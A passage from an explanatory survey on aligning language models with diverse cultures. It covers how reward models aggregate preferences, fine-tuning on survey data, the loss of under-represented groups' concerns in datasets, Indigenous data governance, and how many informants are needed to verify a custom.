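| 25% go back, 25% aunt, 50% distance | 0.575 | 0.725 | 0.350 |

The reward model learns to score going back highest with the first mix and asking an aunt highest with the second. The order of these two answers switches once "keep her distance" makes up more than a fifth of the candidates. A model that writes "keep her distance" by default would therefore influence which of the other two answers scores higher, although nobody ranks "keep her distance" first.

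Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours responses that are broadly acceptable. Here, nobody ranks the aunt last, while 40 people rank going back last. But *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the rule can reject an option that beats every other one head to head, as going back does here. People can reasonably disagree about whether broad acceptability or winning every head-to-head comparison matters more, but the result shouldn't depend on how a model tends to write.

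### Duplicated alternatives

Language models often produce several versions of the same answer, which has a similar effect. Voting researchers call such options clones. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved that when a reward model is trained in the standard way, adding a response almost identical to an existing one can substantially change the scores of the others.

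They illustrated this with descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o-mini. The same model also played three types of annotator, who valued food, art and romance differently. The researchers trained one reward model on the original descriptions and another after adding near-duplicates. Romance had the highest average score before the additions, and art had the highest after.

To correct for this, the researchers give less weight to responses that resemble others. They place the responses in a mathematical space where similar texts lie close together, and weight each one by how much of the space is closer to it than to any other response. If someone adds a copy of a response, the two share roughly the weight that the original had. With this weighting, the average scores for food, art and romance stayed about the same when the researchers added duplicates.

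Someone still has to decide which responses count as similar. "Ask your aunt to mediate" and "ask your older brother to mediate" may look like near-duplicates to software, though a Javanese family might see an important difference. If no candidate response suggests going back, reweighting the others won't add that option. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how common clones are in real preference data, and they used simulated annotators.

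### How a common topic can outvote a rare one

The theorems above assume that the reward model can score each response independently. A real reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so comparisons about one topic can affect its scores on another. An extreme example is a reward model that can judge only how direct a response is. It trains on 900 comparisons about job applications, in which everyone prefers the more direct response, and 100 about apologies to elders, in which everyone prefers the less direct one. It gets the most comparisons right by favouring directness, so it gets all 100 apology comparisons wrong, even though everyone agreed on them.

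A real reward model also takes the prompt as input and can learn that apologies are different, but only if it has enough comparisons about apologies. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that the problem can arise even within a single prompt. If the reward model relies on a limited set of features, it can score one response below another even when every annotator preferred the first.

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) treats users' questions as voters and a model's general strategies as candidates. It constructs a case in which the Borda count rejects the most useful strategy overall because it isn't the best for any single question. By this analogy, if a dataset has nine questions about jobs for every one about apologies, the questions about jobs have nine times as many votes on how the model should generally behave.

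### Training on survey answers

Several groups have tried to teach models a culture's values by fine-tuning them on survey answers. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared this with adding text about customs. The survey answers came from the World Values Survey, and the added text came from Wikipedia articles and NormAd, a collection of social norms and everyday situations. They trained a separate add-on to the model for each of ten cultures, then tested whether the model could recognise texts that people from that culture had labelled as offensive.

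They also measured how distinct the cultures remained. For each culture, they divided the score of its own add-on by the best score any of the ten add-ons achieved on that culture's texts, then averaged the results. A value of 1 means every culture's own add-on did best. Each cell in the table shows this measure first, then the score out of 100 for recognising offensive texts.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
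|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.76 / 29.6 | 0.81 / 39.2 | 0.92 / 48.1 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 0.78 / 31.2 | 0.80 / 37.3 | 0.90 / 46.0 |
| Survey and NormAd | 0.89 / 40.9 | 0.83 / 40.0 | 0.94 / 47.7 |
| All three | 0.76 / 38.2 | 0.73 / 37.9 | 0.86 / 44.1 |

Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that adding narrative material consistently makes the cultures more distinct, but their figures support this only for NormAd. Adding Wikipedia made the cultures slightly more distinct in Llama and slightly less distinct in the other two models, and using all three sources never made them more distinct than using the survey alone. Adding NormAd greatly improved Llama's recognition of offensive texts but made little difference to the other two models. NormAd also introduced different subjects, so the improvement may not be due to its narrative form.

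Llama scored 45.4 on a test of general knowledge before training, 42.8 after training on the survey, and 50.4 after training on the survey and NormAd. After training on NormAd alone, Llama scored only 19.6 and Gemma fell to 8.1. The researchers think the models had become worse at following instructions, which is more plausible than that they had lost most of their knowledge. Training on the survey had the opposite effect on Llama, reducing the share of unusable responses in the test on offensive texts from 21.2% to 10.8%. Some of the gains and losses on tests of culture or knowledge therefore only reflect changes in how often a model answers in the required form.

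Another approach is to train models on conversations in which models act out social situations. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) reports that this improved alignment with cultural values in several models. But because models write the conversations, a custom absent from their own training data would also be missing from the new data.

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) tests how training on surveys affects the variety of opinions a model predicts within a country. Ziaei trained models to predict people's answers to 15 World Values Survey questions from a short description of each person, then tested them on 6 other questions in 12 countries. Accuracy rose from 49.7% to 57.9% for Tulu 3 70B and from 38.4% to about 53% for Qwen 3.5 9B. Giving everyone the most common answer to each question would have scored 52.6%, so Qwen may have learned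 little more than to give common answers, and its gain may not show transfer between topics.

Training made the predictions more accurate but less varied. Ziaei divided the predicted spread of answers by the real spread, as Eriksson and colleagues did, but among the people within each country. The ratio for Tulu fell from 0.64 to 0.50 overall, and for Nigeria it was 0.11 after training. On whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, the trained model predicted "never" for all 1,544 respondents, although Kenyans' average answer was 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 10. That answer is wrong as a prediction of what Kenyans think, even though a company may well want its chatbot to give it.

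Some loss of variety is unavoidable, because people with the same description give different answers. Ziaei estimates that the best possible guesses from these descriptions would keep about 31% of the spread in answers, so keeping 50% isn't bad in itself, but the 11% kept for Nigeria is well below what the descriptions would allow. Survey training wasn't the only cause of the loss, since an earlier stage of general instruction training had already cut the ratio from 1.22 to 0.59. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) reports a similar trade-off between matching a culture's values and preserving diversity, including for models fine-tuned on the same survey.

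### Frequency and importance

A model might also learn to treat topics that appear more often in the data as more important. This is most likely when the prompt leaves the topic open, because fine-tuning pushes a model to give answers in roughly the proportions found in its training data. If 40% of the answers to "Describe a Javanese custom" are about weddings and 1% are about funerals, the model will tend to bring up weddings about forty times as often as funerals, regardless of how important the informants consider each.

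Most questions in these datasets name their topic, so the number of questions on a topic mainly affects how well the model answers them. A model trained on questions about who should speak at a funeral learns to answer those questions, and nothing in the training rewards it for mentioning weddings instead. Informants can also state directly how important something is, and a few such statements might outweigh a large difference in the number of questions on each topic.

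Nobody seems to have tested directly whether fine-tuned models confuse frequency with importance. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) examines a related shortcut in datasets that train models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When the second sentence did follow, its verbs and other predicates tended to be more common words, so a model could learn to treat word frequency as a clue to the right answer. This makes it more plausible that models pick up on frequency in general, but the finding concerns words and logic, not topics and what people care about.

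Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by training one copy of a model on 400 answers about weddings and 40 about funerals, and another on the reverse, then comparing both copies' answers with community members' ratings of the two topics. They should ask each copy to describe a custom, without specifying which one, and separately ask which of the two topics matters more to the community, because a model could mention weddings far more often and still answer the second question correctly.

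## Under-represented groups: who gets to steer and what is missed

A group is under-represented when its members or concerns appear in the data less than their numbers or needs warrant. The definition includes concerns because researchers can recruit a minority in proportion to its size and still collect almost nothing about what matters to it.

### Three kinds of absence

A whole community may be missing from the data. *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (2026) describes some cultural knowledge as "offline", meaning that datasets gathered from the web don't contain it. Tests of models can also leave out a community. *GPT is Not an Annotator* (Felkner, Thompson and May, 2024) points out that StereoSet, a test of whether language models prefer stereotyped sentences, covers prejudice about Christianity, Islam and Hinduism but not Judaism. A model could do well on StereoSet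 and still repeat antisemitic stereotypes.

A community may also be included while some of its subgroups are missing. Felkner and colleagues surveyed 203 Jewish people about antisemitism in late 2023 and turned the answers into a test called WinoSemitism. Most respondents were white, American and Ashkenazi (with family origins in central or eastern Europe). Very few were Sephardi, Mizrahi or Persian Jews, so the test probably lacks many of the stereotypes specific to those groups. On average, 20 models preferred the antisemitic sentence 69% of the time overall, and 84% when it was about Jewish women. The researchers treat the second figure as anecdotal because few respondents had described stereotypes about subgroups, but it suggests that bias against a subgroup can be much worse than the overall score indicates.

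Small projects can easily miss a minority by chance. If researchers draw $n$ informants at random from a population where a group's share is $s$, the chance that none of them belongs to the group is $(1-s)^n$. For a group that makes up 5% of the population, that chance is 46% with 15 informants and 63% with nine, the number of Nigerians who used Culture Explorer.

The remaining kind of absence is the hardest to notice, because the group's members did take part. Suppose 5% of a project's Javanese informants are Christians, and everyone contributes the same number of items. The Christians spend a fifth of their items on concerns of their own, such as how to receive Muslim neighbours at Christmas. Their other items, like everyone else's, are about weddings, food and respect for elders. Of 1,000 pooled items, the number on the Christians' own concerns is

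$$1{,}000\times 0.05\times 0.2=10.$$

The researchers could truthfully report that they had recruited Christians in proportion. But if those concerns include marriage, burial, schooling, holidays and relations with neighbours, the dataset has about two items on each. The formula for splitting training examples would give these concerns about 45 items, even if they came up in only 1% of the finished model's conversations. (This treats everything else as a single, equally difficult topic and sets $b$ at 0.5.)

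### Quotas, oversampling and separate sessions

A quota sets how many people researchers recruit from each group. It ensures that a 5% minority makes up 5% of the informants, but the dataset still has only ten items on the minority's concerns. Oversampling means recruiting more members of a group than its share of the population calls for. In separate sessions, members of the group meet without the majority and may bring up their own concerns more often, since they don't have to explain the background or worry about giving offence. In the table, three fifths of their items from separate sessions are about these concerns, a figure chosen only for illustration.

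| Arrangement | Items from the minority | Share on its own concerns | Items on its own concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota of 5% | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| Oversampling to 25% | 250 | 20% | 50 |
| Separate sessions, 5% of informants | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| Separate sessions and oversampling | 250 | 60% | 150 |

Researchers who oversample a minority often weight the answers afterwards to match the population. Here they would multiply each of the minority's items by 0.2 (0.05 ÷ 0.25), so its 50 items would count as 10. They would know more reliably what the minority thinks, but its concerns would have no more influence on the model than without oversampling. To give those concerns more influence, the researchers have to decide that they should count for more than the group's share of the population.

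Someone also has to choose which groups to include. Yao and colleagues recruited people to cover the likely differences within each community, without trying to match its population exactly. They found that people within a culture differ nearly as much as whole cultures do. A crude list of groups can miss these differences. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain that Malaysians commonly use the categories Malay, Chinese, Indian and "Other", and that "Other" includes many different indigenous communities. Researchers could fill a quota for "Other" from just one of these communities.

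Region matters in Malaysia as well. In a 2024 survey of young Malaysians that Chua and colleagues cite, 49% favoured keeping the privileges of the Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous peoples) and 48% favoured equal treatment regardless of race and religion. Among Malays, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of East Malaysians preferred equal treatment. A sample that matched the country's ethnic mix but included nobody from East Malaysia could therefore misrepresent the country's views.

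### Three ways of sharing out the choice

Recruiting under-represented groups separately doesn't necessarily let them choose the topics. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) held eight focus groups with 44 Americans, two each for women, Latinos, African Americans and Southeast Asians. Before the sessions, experts on abuse of these groups listed themes of hostile speech. A language model then wrote conversations on each theme between a provocative user and a chatbot, and the researchers picked 6 to 10 for each session, preferring ambiguous ones. Participants rated how appropriate the chatbot's replies were, then discussed them for 90 minutes.

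Participants could skip an example or leave the study, but they couldn't replace an example with one on another subject. Each group's first session included a question about which themes were missing, and the researchers used the answers when preparing the second. But the second session had different participants, so the people who named the missing themes never got to discuss examples of them.

The researchers turned the comments into 38 rules and compared them with the published rules for the chatbots Claude, Llama 2 and Google DeepMind's Sparrow. They labelled each rule with one or more categories. Impartiality accounted for 10 of the 47 labels on the participants' rules, 1 of the 24 on Sparrow's, and none on Claude's or Llama 2's. Avoiding harm accounted for 11% of the labels on the participants' rules and 31% to 73% on the chatbots' rules.

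This is weak evidence that under-represented groups care more about impartiality than other people do. The researchers deliberately chose conversations in which a chatbot might be subtly biased, so it isn't surprising that many of the resulting rules were about bias. The categories also affected the result, because the principles for Claude and Llama 2 that mention freedom from discrimination were classified under human rights. In addition, no focus group represented people outside the four communities.

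The specific objections are more informative. In one conversation, a user from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship, and the chatbot treats five years in the software industry as evidence that the user is no longer underprivileged. A participant objected that the cost could determine whether someone went on to higher education, so the chatbot shouldn't discourage people at the outset. In the African American group, a participant criticised an answer about unequal access to computers for leaving out the poorer services that states provide to black schools. A developer probably wouldn't have noticed either problem by following a general rule against harmful advice.

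Samiksha, a project that tests chatbots on health questions in India, gave outsiders more say in choosing topics. For *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) interviewed representatives of five civil-society organisations that work on health. The researchers drew eight themes from the interviews, including maternal health and care for older people, and added a ninth category for everything else. Fifteen paid workers, five each for Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, then wrote 810 questions spread evenly over the categories. They could skip any theme. The researchers kept reproductive health on the list because the organisations said women might find it easier to raise with a chatbot than with their families.

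Many medical tests for language models use exam questions with one correct answer. The Samiksha workers asked questions such as whether wearing jeans at night makes women less likely to have children, and what to do when older women at home say to breastfeed immediately after birth but the hospital's doctors prevent it. The second question is about both medicine and whose authority counts in the family. The researchers didn't write model answers, because many of the questions had no single correct answer.

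The workers' choices still depended on the researchers' examples. An example about snakebite led to several questions about rat bites, and one about pregnant women avoiding mango and jackfruit may have inspired a question about papaya leaves. Workers could also skip themes, and if the people who find reproductive health hardest to discuss skip it, the questions on it will come from people more comfortable with the subject.

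Participants can also choose the qualities by which a chatbot is judged. The best-known list is "helpful, honest and harmless". *Desired behaviors*, an article on ethics in machine learning, recounts that researchers adopted it in 2021 partly because it was "simple and memorable". In *CALMA*, Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked two groups to make their own lists for a chatbot that teaches history to high-school students. One group was 11 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the other was 15 professionals from India.

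The researchers fixed the chatbot's purpose, but participants could talk to it about any part of history. The MIT students asked about topics like the assassination of Malcolm X, while the Indian group asked about colonial rule and Kashmir. Participants labelled what they noticed in the replies, then met to agree on the qualities that mattered. The labels for one account of Thanksgiving ranged from "factual" to "racially biased". Both groups often used the word "bias". A researcher who merged their labels without asking what they meant would have missed that the Indian group mostly meant religious and colonial bias, while the MIT group mostly meant racial and cultural bias.

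The MIT group settled on six qualities, including whether the chatbot explains how an event affected different groups of people. The Indian group named 11, including whether an answer shows which powers stand behind its sources and whether a teacher can change the school of thought it follows. Both of these could fall under honesty or helpfulness, but an annotator given only those two words would probably not look for either quality.

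Neither group was under-represented in the usual sense, and men were over-represented in both, so CALMA mainly shows that the procedure can work. Participants also needed training. Their first labels included "summary" and "conclusion", which are not values, and they named more values after the researchers improved the training. Raman (2024), in *Empowering Community-Driven Determination of Values for Language Models*, argues that unfamiliarity with AI limits what people can contribute. But training can teach people which answers the researchers hope for. Soni and colleagues tried to avoid this by taking their training examples from an unrelated subject.

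### Losing a concern after someone has raised it

Researchers can hear a concern and still leave it out of the finished dataset. For *WinoQueer*, Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) asked 295 LGBTQ+ people which stereotypes had harmed them. Respondents answered in their own words and could skip questions or stop. The researchers read every answer, drew 182 statements from them, and built 45,540 sentence pairs, each making the same claim about an LGBTQ+ person and about someone who isn't. Some earlier tests had treated LGBTQ+ identity as a single attribute, so they couldn't detect prejudice against bisexual people in particular.

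*GPT is Not an Annotator* used GPT-3.5 Turbo to extract the statements from the same survey answers, and made the task easier by telling the model how many statements to find. Human reviewers then checked the results. The table shows some of the groups, and its rows don't add up to 100% because a few outputs were wrong in other ways.

| Group the answers concerned | Correct | Correct except for grammar | Opposite of the answer | Not in the answer |
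|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gay | 57% | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| Lesbian | 35% | 18% | 29% | 12% |
| Bisexual | 31% | 21% | 2% | 43% |
| Pansexual | 18% | 35% | 0% | 41% |
| Asexual | 13% | 50% | 8% | 25% |
| All LGBTQ+ answers | 38% | 22% | 6% | 31% |

When lesbians described men catcalling them, the model wrote "Lesbians catcall others". For most answers that mentioned any stereotype about queer sexuality, it described the group as promiscuous. Respondents had chosen the subject and described it in their own words, but the model replaced their accounts with a stereotype it had already learned.

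The researchers conclude that extraction was especially bad for lesbian, bisexual, pansexual and asexual people. For asexual people, this depends on counting grammatical mistakes as errors. If those are ignored, the model got 63% of their statements right, slightly above the overall figure of 60%. The groups were also small, and the percentages for lesbians are consistent with only 17 outputs, five of them reversed.

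The researchers also scored 20 models on both versions of the test. Scores on the version built with help from GPT-3.5 explained only 14% of the variation in scores on the human version ($R^2=0.14$), compared with 73% for WinoSemitism. A current model would almost certainly extract the statements better, but the experiment is still a good reason to check a model's summaries against the original answers separately for each subgroup. The error rate for the whole community could look acceptable even if one subgroup's answers were reversed in the summaries.

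A community's concerns can also be lost when a model judges the results. Samiksha's workers and two language models scored the same answers to the health questions. The models' scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with the workers' scores. The workers penalised missing information and weaknesses in their own languages more heavily than the models did. Some of the disagreement may come from differences among the workers, whose scores varied much more than the models' did. But if the models had done all the judging, the community would have chosen the questions but had almost no say over what counted as a good answer.

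Choosing a single best answer causes a similar loss. Chua and colleagues give the example of when Malaysia became independent. The answer could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed, including Sabah and Sarawak. A reward model that learns only the more popular answer will discard the other, even if many of the people who chose 1957 would also have accepted 1963.

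To see how often this happens, the researchers asked 20 Malaysians which of three model-written answers were acceptable, with three people judging each prompt. For 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two people accepted more than one of the answers. But participants accepted 65% of all the answers, and random acceptance at that rate would have given a figure of about 80%. The result is evidence that people found most answers acceptable, but not that the discarded answers belonged to particular communities. The participants' written reasons are better evidence for that.

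### Experiences without a shared name

An open question can only draw out what people can put into words. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "hermeneutical injustice" for cases where people can't make sense of an important part of their experience, or can't explain it to others, because their group has had too little influence on society's shared concepts. Her best-known example is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after repeated unwanted advances from a professor. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she could only give personal reasons for leaving, and her claim failed. Wood and other women later compared their experiences and settled on the term "sexual harassment".

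Fricker distinguishes this from testimonial injustice, in which a listener believes someone less because of prejudice. Better listening would help with testimonial injustice, but it would not have given Wood a word for what had happened.

Her case would have been hard to capture with any of the main ways of choosing topics. Researchers writing a questionnaire about work in 1974 would probably not have listed sexual harassment. Someone given an empty text box might have written about pay or hours, which she had words for. A model that selected topics by uncertainty score would have had no score for a topic that wasn't on its list.

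Asking about events is more promising than asking for topics. People can answer "Tell me about a time you wanted to leave a job" without having a name for the problem. They can also react to a concrete example without one, which may be an advantage of STELA's conversations despite the researchers' control over them. Someone can feel that a reply is wrong before she can state the rule it breaks. Group sessions may help too, since Wood and the other women found the term by talking to one another, and a person answering alone might see the same experience as personal bad luck.

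The philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus has objected that marginalised groups often do have words for their experience, but others refuse to learn them. If so, an open question may work well, but a researcher or model that then translates an unfamiliar term into the nearest common one can remove the distinction the group created the term to make.

A widely shared word can also be wrong for some groups. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026), an article on assistive technology, reports that many Indigenous peoples reject "disability" as an alien Western idea and instead celebrate each person's uniqueness and contribution to the community. If a questionnaire has a heading for disability, they can answer in terms they don't accept or leave the section blank, and either response would look like ordinary data about disability.

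### Spokespeople, recruitment and work

Researchers who can't reach every member of a group often turn to organisations that speak for it. In Samiksha, representatives of these organisations warned that their observations were no substitute for hearing from users. They also disagreed about how to answer, with one organisation favouring reassuring, even slightly optimistic answers and another wanting complete facts with references. Four of the five organisations already ran health chatbots, so they had useful evidence about what people ask, but they were probably also more inclined to see a chatbot as the right kind of help.

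The workers who wrote the questions were also a narrow group. Fourteen of the 15 had at least an undergraduate education, all were between 19 and 36, and all used chatbots regularly. The questions about care for older people therefore came from people who might provide that care. A 75-year-old woman might have asked, for example, how to stop her children from managing her food.

Other projects have had similar limits. The WinoQueer survey recruited English speakers through university mailing lists, online communities and social media, and STELA required participants to speak fluent English and join a video call. Culture Explorer's informants came from a freelancing website. These methods find people who are easy to contact and used to explaining themselves in writing. Within their group, they may be the people whose views are already best represented online. Researchers could recruit through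 clinics, markets or places of worship and record spoken answers, but this would cost more and might give local leaders more control over who took part.

Samiksha paid workers 10 rupees per question but did not pay organisations for the work of supplying themes, though Hamna and colleagues plan to do so as the project grows. The organisations were willing to give a few hours but had no time to write questions and answers. The workers at first found writing questions from scratch harder than the translation and transcription they were used to.

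The work can be distressing too. The people who extracted statements for WinoQueer and WinoSemitism spent hours reading about hatred and violence against their own communities, which was one reason for trying GPT-3.5. Felkner and colleagues point out that without funding, such a project either costs too much or depends on people working for free. Some members of a group may reasonably prefer to answer ten prepared questions, so researchers shouldn't assume that more control always benefits the person who gets it.

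### The right to withhold knowledge

Some gaps in the data are deliberate. The Smithsonian Institution, the American museum and research organisation, recognises in a 2019 policy that a community may consider certain material private to particular people or clans, or may be harmed if outsiders see it. Carroll, Garba and colleagues (2020), in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, discuss this policy as an opportunity for their own principles, which began with an Indigenous-led workshop in Botswana in 2018.

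The CARE principles for Indigenous data are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Indigenous peoples should benefit from data about them and decide how others may use it. People who work with the data have a responsibility to build respectful relationships with Indigenous communities and help them develop their own ability to use it. Under the ethics principle, Indigenous peoples themselves assess the possible benefits and harms. CARE complements an earlier set of principles called FAIR, which asks researchers to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A public dataset of clan stories could satisfy FAIR and still violate the clan's authority to control the stories.

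Ordinary research consent comes from individuals. STELA, Samiksha and WinoQueer all let participants skip material or topics, but under CARE a participant might not have the right to share something even if she wanted to. Suppose the harvest ceremony found in only one Javanese village is secret. A system that looks for gaps in a model's knowledge would generate questions about the ceremony, and a bonus for long answers would pay an informant to reveal it. The village could not take her answer back once researchers had published it.

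Researchers could offer "we don't share this" as an answer separate from "I don't know" and "this doesn't apply". When someone chooses it, the system should stop asking about that subject, including in follow-up questions. Researchers could also let the community review the material before release. Even a record that a subject is secret may reveal too much, so the community should decide whether to keep that record.

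A community can collect its own data and still withhold it from outsiders. *IKTRACE* (2026) describes how Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand, turned down companies that wanted to buy its recordings and wrote its own licence for the use of its language data. *Lighting The Way For Those Not Here* (2026), a paper about missing and murdered Indigenous people, includes a call for Indigenous "data keepers" to hold data about them because it is sacred. Those making this call want the data to exist because it may help find people and prevent deaths, but they want their own communities to look after it.

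Collective control can conflict with the interests of a subgroup. Leaders might want to keep quiet about violence within families, for example, while the women affected want outsiders to know. The CARE principles give authority to Indigenous peoples, who have their own forms of governance, but the principles alone can't settle who should decide in such a case. A researcher who consults only one side risks silencing the women or publishing something the community had a right to keep private. Talking to the leaders and the women separately would at least reveal the disagreement before anything became public.

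## Weighing informant control against efficiency

Letting informants choose the topics usually takes longer than asking them prepared questions. Whether the extra time is justified depends on what researchers mean by efficiency and how much control the informants really gain.

### What counts as efficient

The simplest measure of efficiency is cost per answer. New knowledge per hour is more useful for improving a model, because it counts only the answers that the model couldn't have given. But it gives a rule about farewell gifts for colleagues the same weight as one about funerals. Researchers can instead count only new answers on subjects that most of the community considers important, since those correct the errors its members would most want fixed.

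In a hypothetical project, a researcher pays informants $20 an hour and tries three methods. Prepared questions take 3 minutes each. Of the answers, 10% are new to the model, and half of those new answers are on subjects that most informants consider important. Questions that the model chooses because it is unsure take 5 minutes each. Half the answers are new, and 20% of those are on such subjects. When informants choose the topic and write from scratch, each answer takes 10 minutes, 40% of the answers are new, and 75% of those are on such subjects.

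| Method | Cost per answer | New answers per hour | New answers per hour on important subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared questions | $1.00 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Questions the model chooses | $1.67 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| Topics informants choose | $3.33 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

Each method does best on one measure. Free choice leads in the last column only if more than half of its new answers concern important subjects, and researchers seldom measure that share. The table also omits the cost of the researchers' time. Writing and translating a good questionnaire can take weeks. That adds little to the cost of each answer in a survey of 90 societies, but in a study of one village it might cost more than the informants' pay.

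### How to measure control

Researchers can measure informants' control by the share of topics that informants came up with themselves and by the override rate, which is how often they changed or deleted a suggestion. Researchers should also record whether informants could change the list of seed topics, the filter and the final use of the data.

*Mixed Initiative in Dialogue* (Walker and Whittaker, 1990) measured who had control in 1,862 turns of conversation. It counted a speaker as in control when she stated something, gave an order or asked a question, but not when she was only answering the other person's question. A reply such as "uh-huh" left control with the other person. The expert controlled 60% of the turns on a radio programme about personal finance, 51% in calls to a software helpline, and 91% in an experiment in which people put together a plastic water pump on the expert's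 instructions.

Control also changed hands differently in the advice conversations and the pump experiment. The financial and software experts often signalled that they had finished, for example by summing up, which let the other person take over. The pump instructors rarely summed up, so the apprentices had to interrupt, mostly to report that something had gone wrong. Apprentices made 73% of the interruptions in the pump experiment, while clients made 29% of those in the advice conversations.

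By these rules, an informant who answers 50 prepared questions never has control, even if she writes three pages on each. One who changes "Christmas" to "Idul Fitri" does take control, like the apprentice who interrupts to say that a part doesn't fit, but this depends on her willingness to correct the tool. A tool that regularly asked what she would like to discuss next would give shy or deferential people a better chance of taking control.

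An informant can lead a conversation without deciding its purpose. The later paper *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions* separates "dialogue initiative", the lead in what people are discussing at the moment, from "task initiative", the lead in developing their plan. An informant could talk about Idul Fitri for an hour while the plan to collect 500 norms about gifts stayed as the researcher wrote it. Walker and Whittaker also point out that the topic can change without a change of control, and vice versa, so researchers need to count topics separately from changes of control.

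An informant's override rate, the share of suggestions she changes, is hard to interpret by itself. If she changes 60 of 200 suggestions (30%), she may have had a lot of control, or the suggestions may have been bad. If she changes only 2%, the suggestions may have been good, or she may have been tired. Researchers could plant a few suggestions that they know to be wrong. If informants leave most of those unchanged, a low override rate is weak evidence that they agreed with the rest.

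Researchers should also count the topics informants introduced before and after filtering. If informants introduce 10 of 40 topics, their share is 25%. If a filter then removes eight of their topics and no others, their share falls to 2 of 32, or 6%. A high share can also overstate informants' control. In New York's wiki survey, respondents supplied most of the ideas but couldn't change the question.

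### How many informants a question needs

If each informant picks her own topics, the dataset may contain only one person's account of each custom, and researchers have to check that account with others. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) shows how many people that takes.

An anthropologist in an unfamiliar place knows neither the right answers nor which informants know them. The cultural consensus model estimates both from how often informants agree. It assumes that each question has one right answer for the whole group, that informants answer independently of one another, and that all the questions are equally difficult. An informant's competence, $D$, is the probability that she knows an answer. When she doesn't know, she guesses among $L$ options. Two informants $i$ and $j$ should then give the same answer on a share of questions equal to

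$$M_{ij}=D_iD_j+\frac{1-D_iD_j}{L}.$$

For yes-or-no questions, this means $D_iD_j=2M_{ij}-1$. Say informants A and B match on 78% of the questions, A and C on 74%, and B and C on 71%. The products of each pair's competences are then 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42, so A's competence is 0.8, B's is 0.7 and C's is 0.6. With more informants the equations rarely fit exactly, so researchers use factor analysis to find the closest solution. They then give more weight to the answers of the more competent informants.

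Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. The competences they estimated from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with the students' real scores. The method got only one of the 40 answers wrong. Most of the students wrongly believed that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton, and the method can't distinguish a mistake that most people share from knowledge.

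Their table of sample sizes shows that if average competence is 0.7, nine informants are enough to classify at least 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly with at least 99% confidence. The reasoning is fairly simple. Each informant answers correctly with a probability of 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85. If six say yes and three say no, the odds in favour of yes are

$$\left(\frac{0.85}{0.15}\right)^{6-3}\approx 182\text{ to }1,$$

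and the chance that at least six of the nine answer correctly is about 97%. If average competence is only 0.5, researchers need 23 informants.

Checking a custom this way costs $1.50 if nine people each take half a minute to say whether they recognise it. That is less than half the price of the original answer in the invented project. Finding the nine people is harder, since no ethnic group in the Culture Explorer study had that many informants.

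### When a community is divided

The calculation assumes that a right answer exists. Romney and colleagues also analysed data from a Guatemalan town, where informants had sorted 27 diseases by whether they were contagious and by whether they needed "hot" or "cold" medicines, a traditional distinction. For contagion, one factor explained 69% of the variation in agreement between informants and the next explained 8%, as expected if people share a body of knowledge. For hot and cold medicines, the two largest factors explained 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 informants had negative values on the larger one. Romney and colleagues concluded that the townspeople had no coherent shared beliefs about which diseases needed which medicines, so the model couldn't supply right answers.

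Researchers who skip this test can end up very confident and wrong. Say 60% of a community thinks a niece should go back to an uncle who refuses to forgive her, and 40% thinks she shouldn't. A researcher asks nine people at random and applies the same arithmetic, having estimated their competence at 0.7 from other questions. There is a 58% chance that at least six of them will give the same answer, which would leave the researcher more than 99% confident that it is the single right one. In about one in six of those cases, it will be the minority's answer.

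The test can miss this because it applies to a whole set of questions. A community that agrees on 39 customs and splits on the fortieth would probably pass. Romney and colleagues warn against putting too much faith in the result for any one question. The model can also make a minority look ignorant. If most informants are Muslims, a Javanese Christian who gives different answers about feasts gets a low competence score, and her answers count for less. Where researchers suspect a split, they should analyse the groups separately and record both answers.

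Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied the model to ten language models' answers to the World Values Survey and compared them with people's answers in ten countries. On corruption, the language models' consensus matched the human one on 80% of questions in countries with many ethnic groups and 88% in more uniform ones. On science and technology, the figures were only 36% and 48%. On both subjects, the language models agreed with one another more than people did. Pothugunta and Lalor caution that a high competence score in their study means closeness to the majority, not better knowledge of the culture.

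Replacing informants with models saves money but leaves the community with no control over what is collected. *CAReDiO* (2025), which presents a method for generating cultural training data, has models play several members of a culture and extracts their consensus. This was more accurate and more stable than using a single role. But models learn from much of the same text, so their answers aren't independent, and agreement among nine models is much weaker evidence than agreement among nine people.

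### Deciding what people discuss is a form of power

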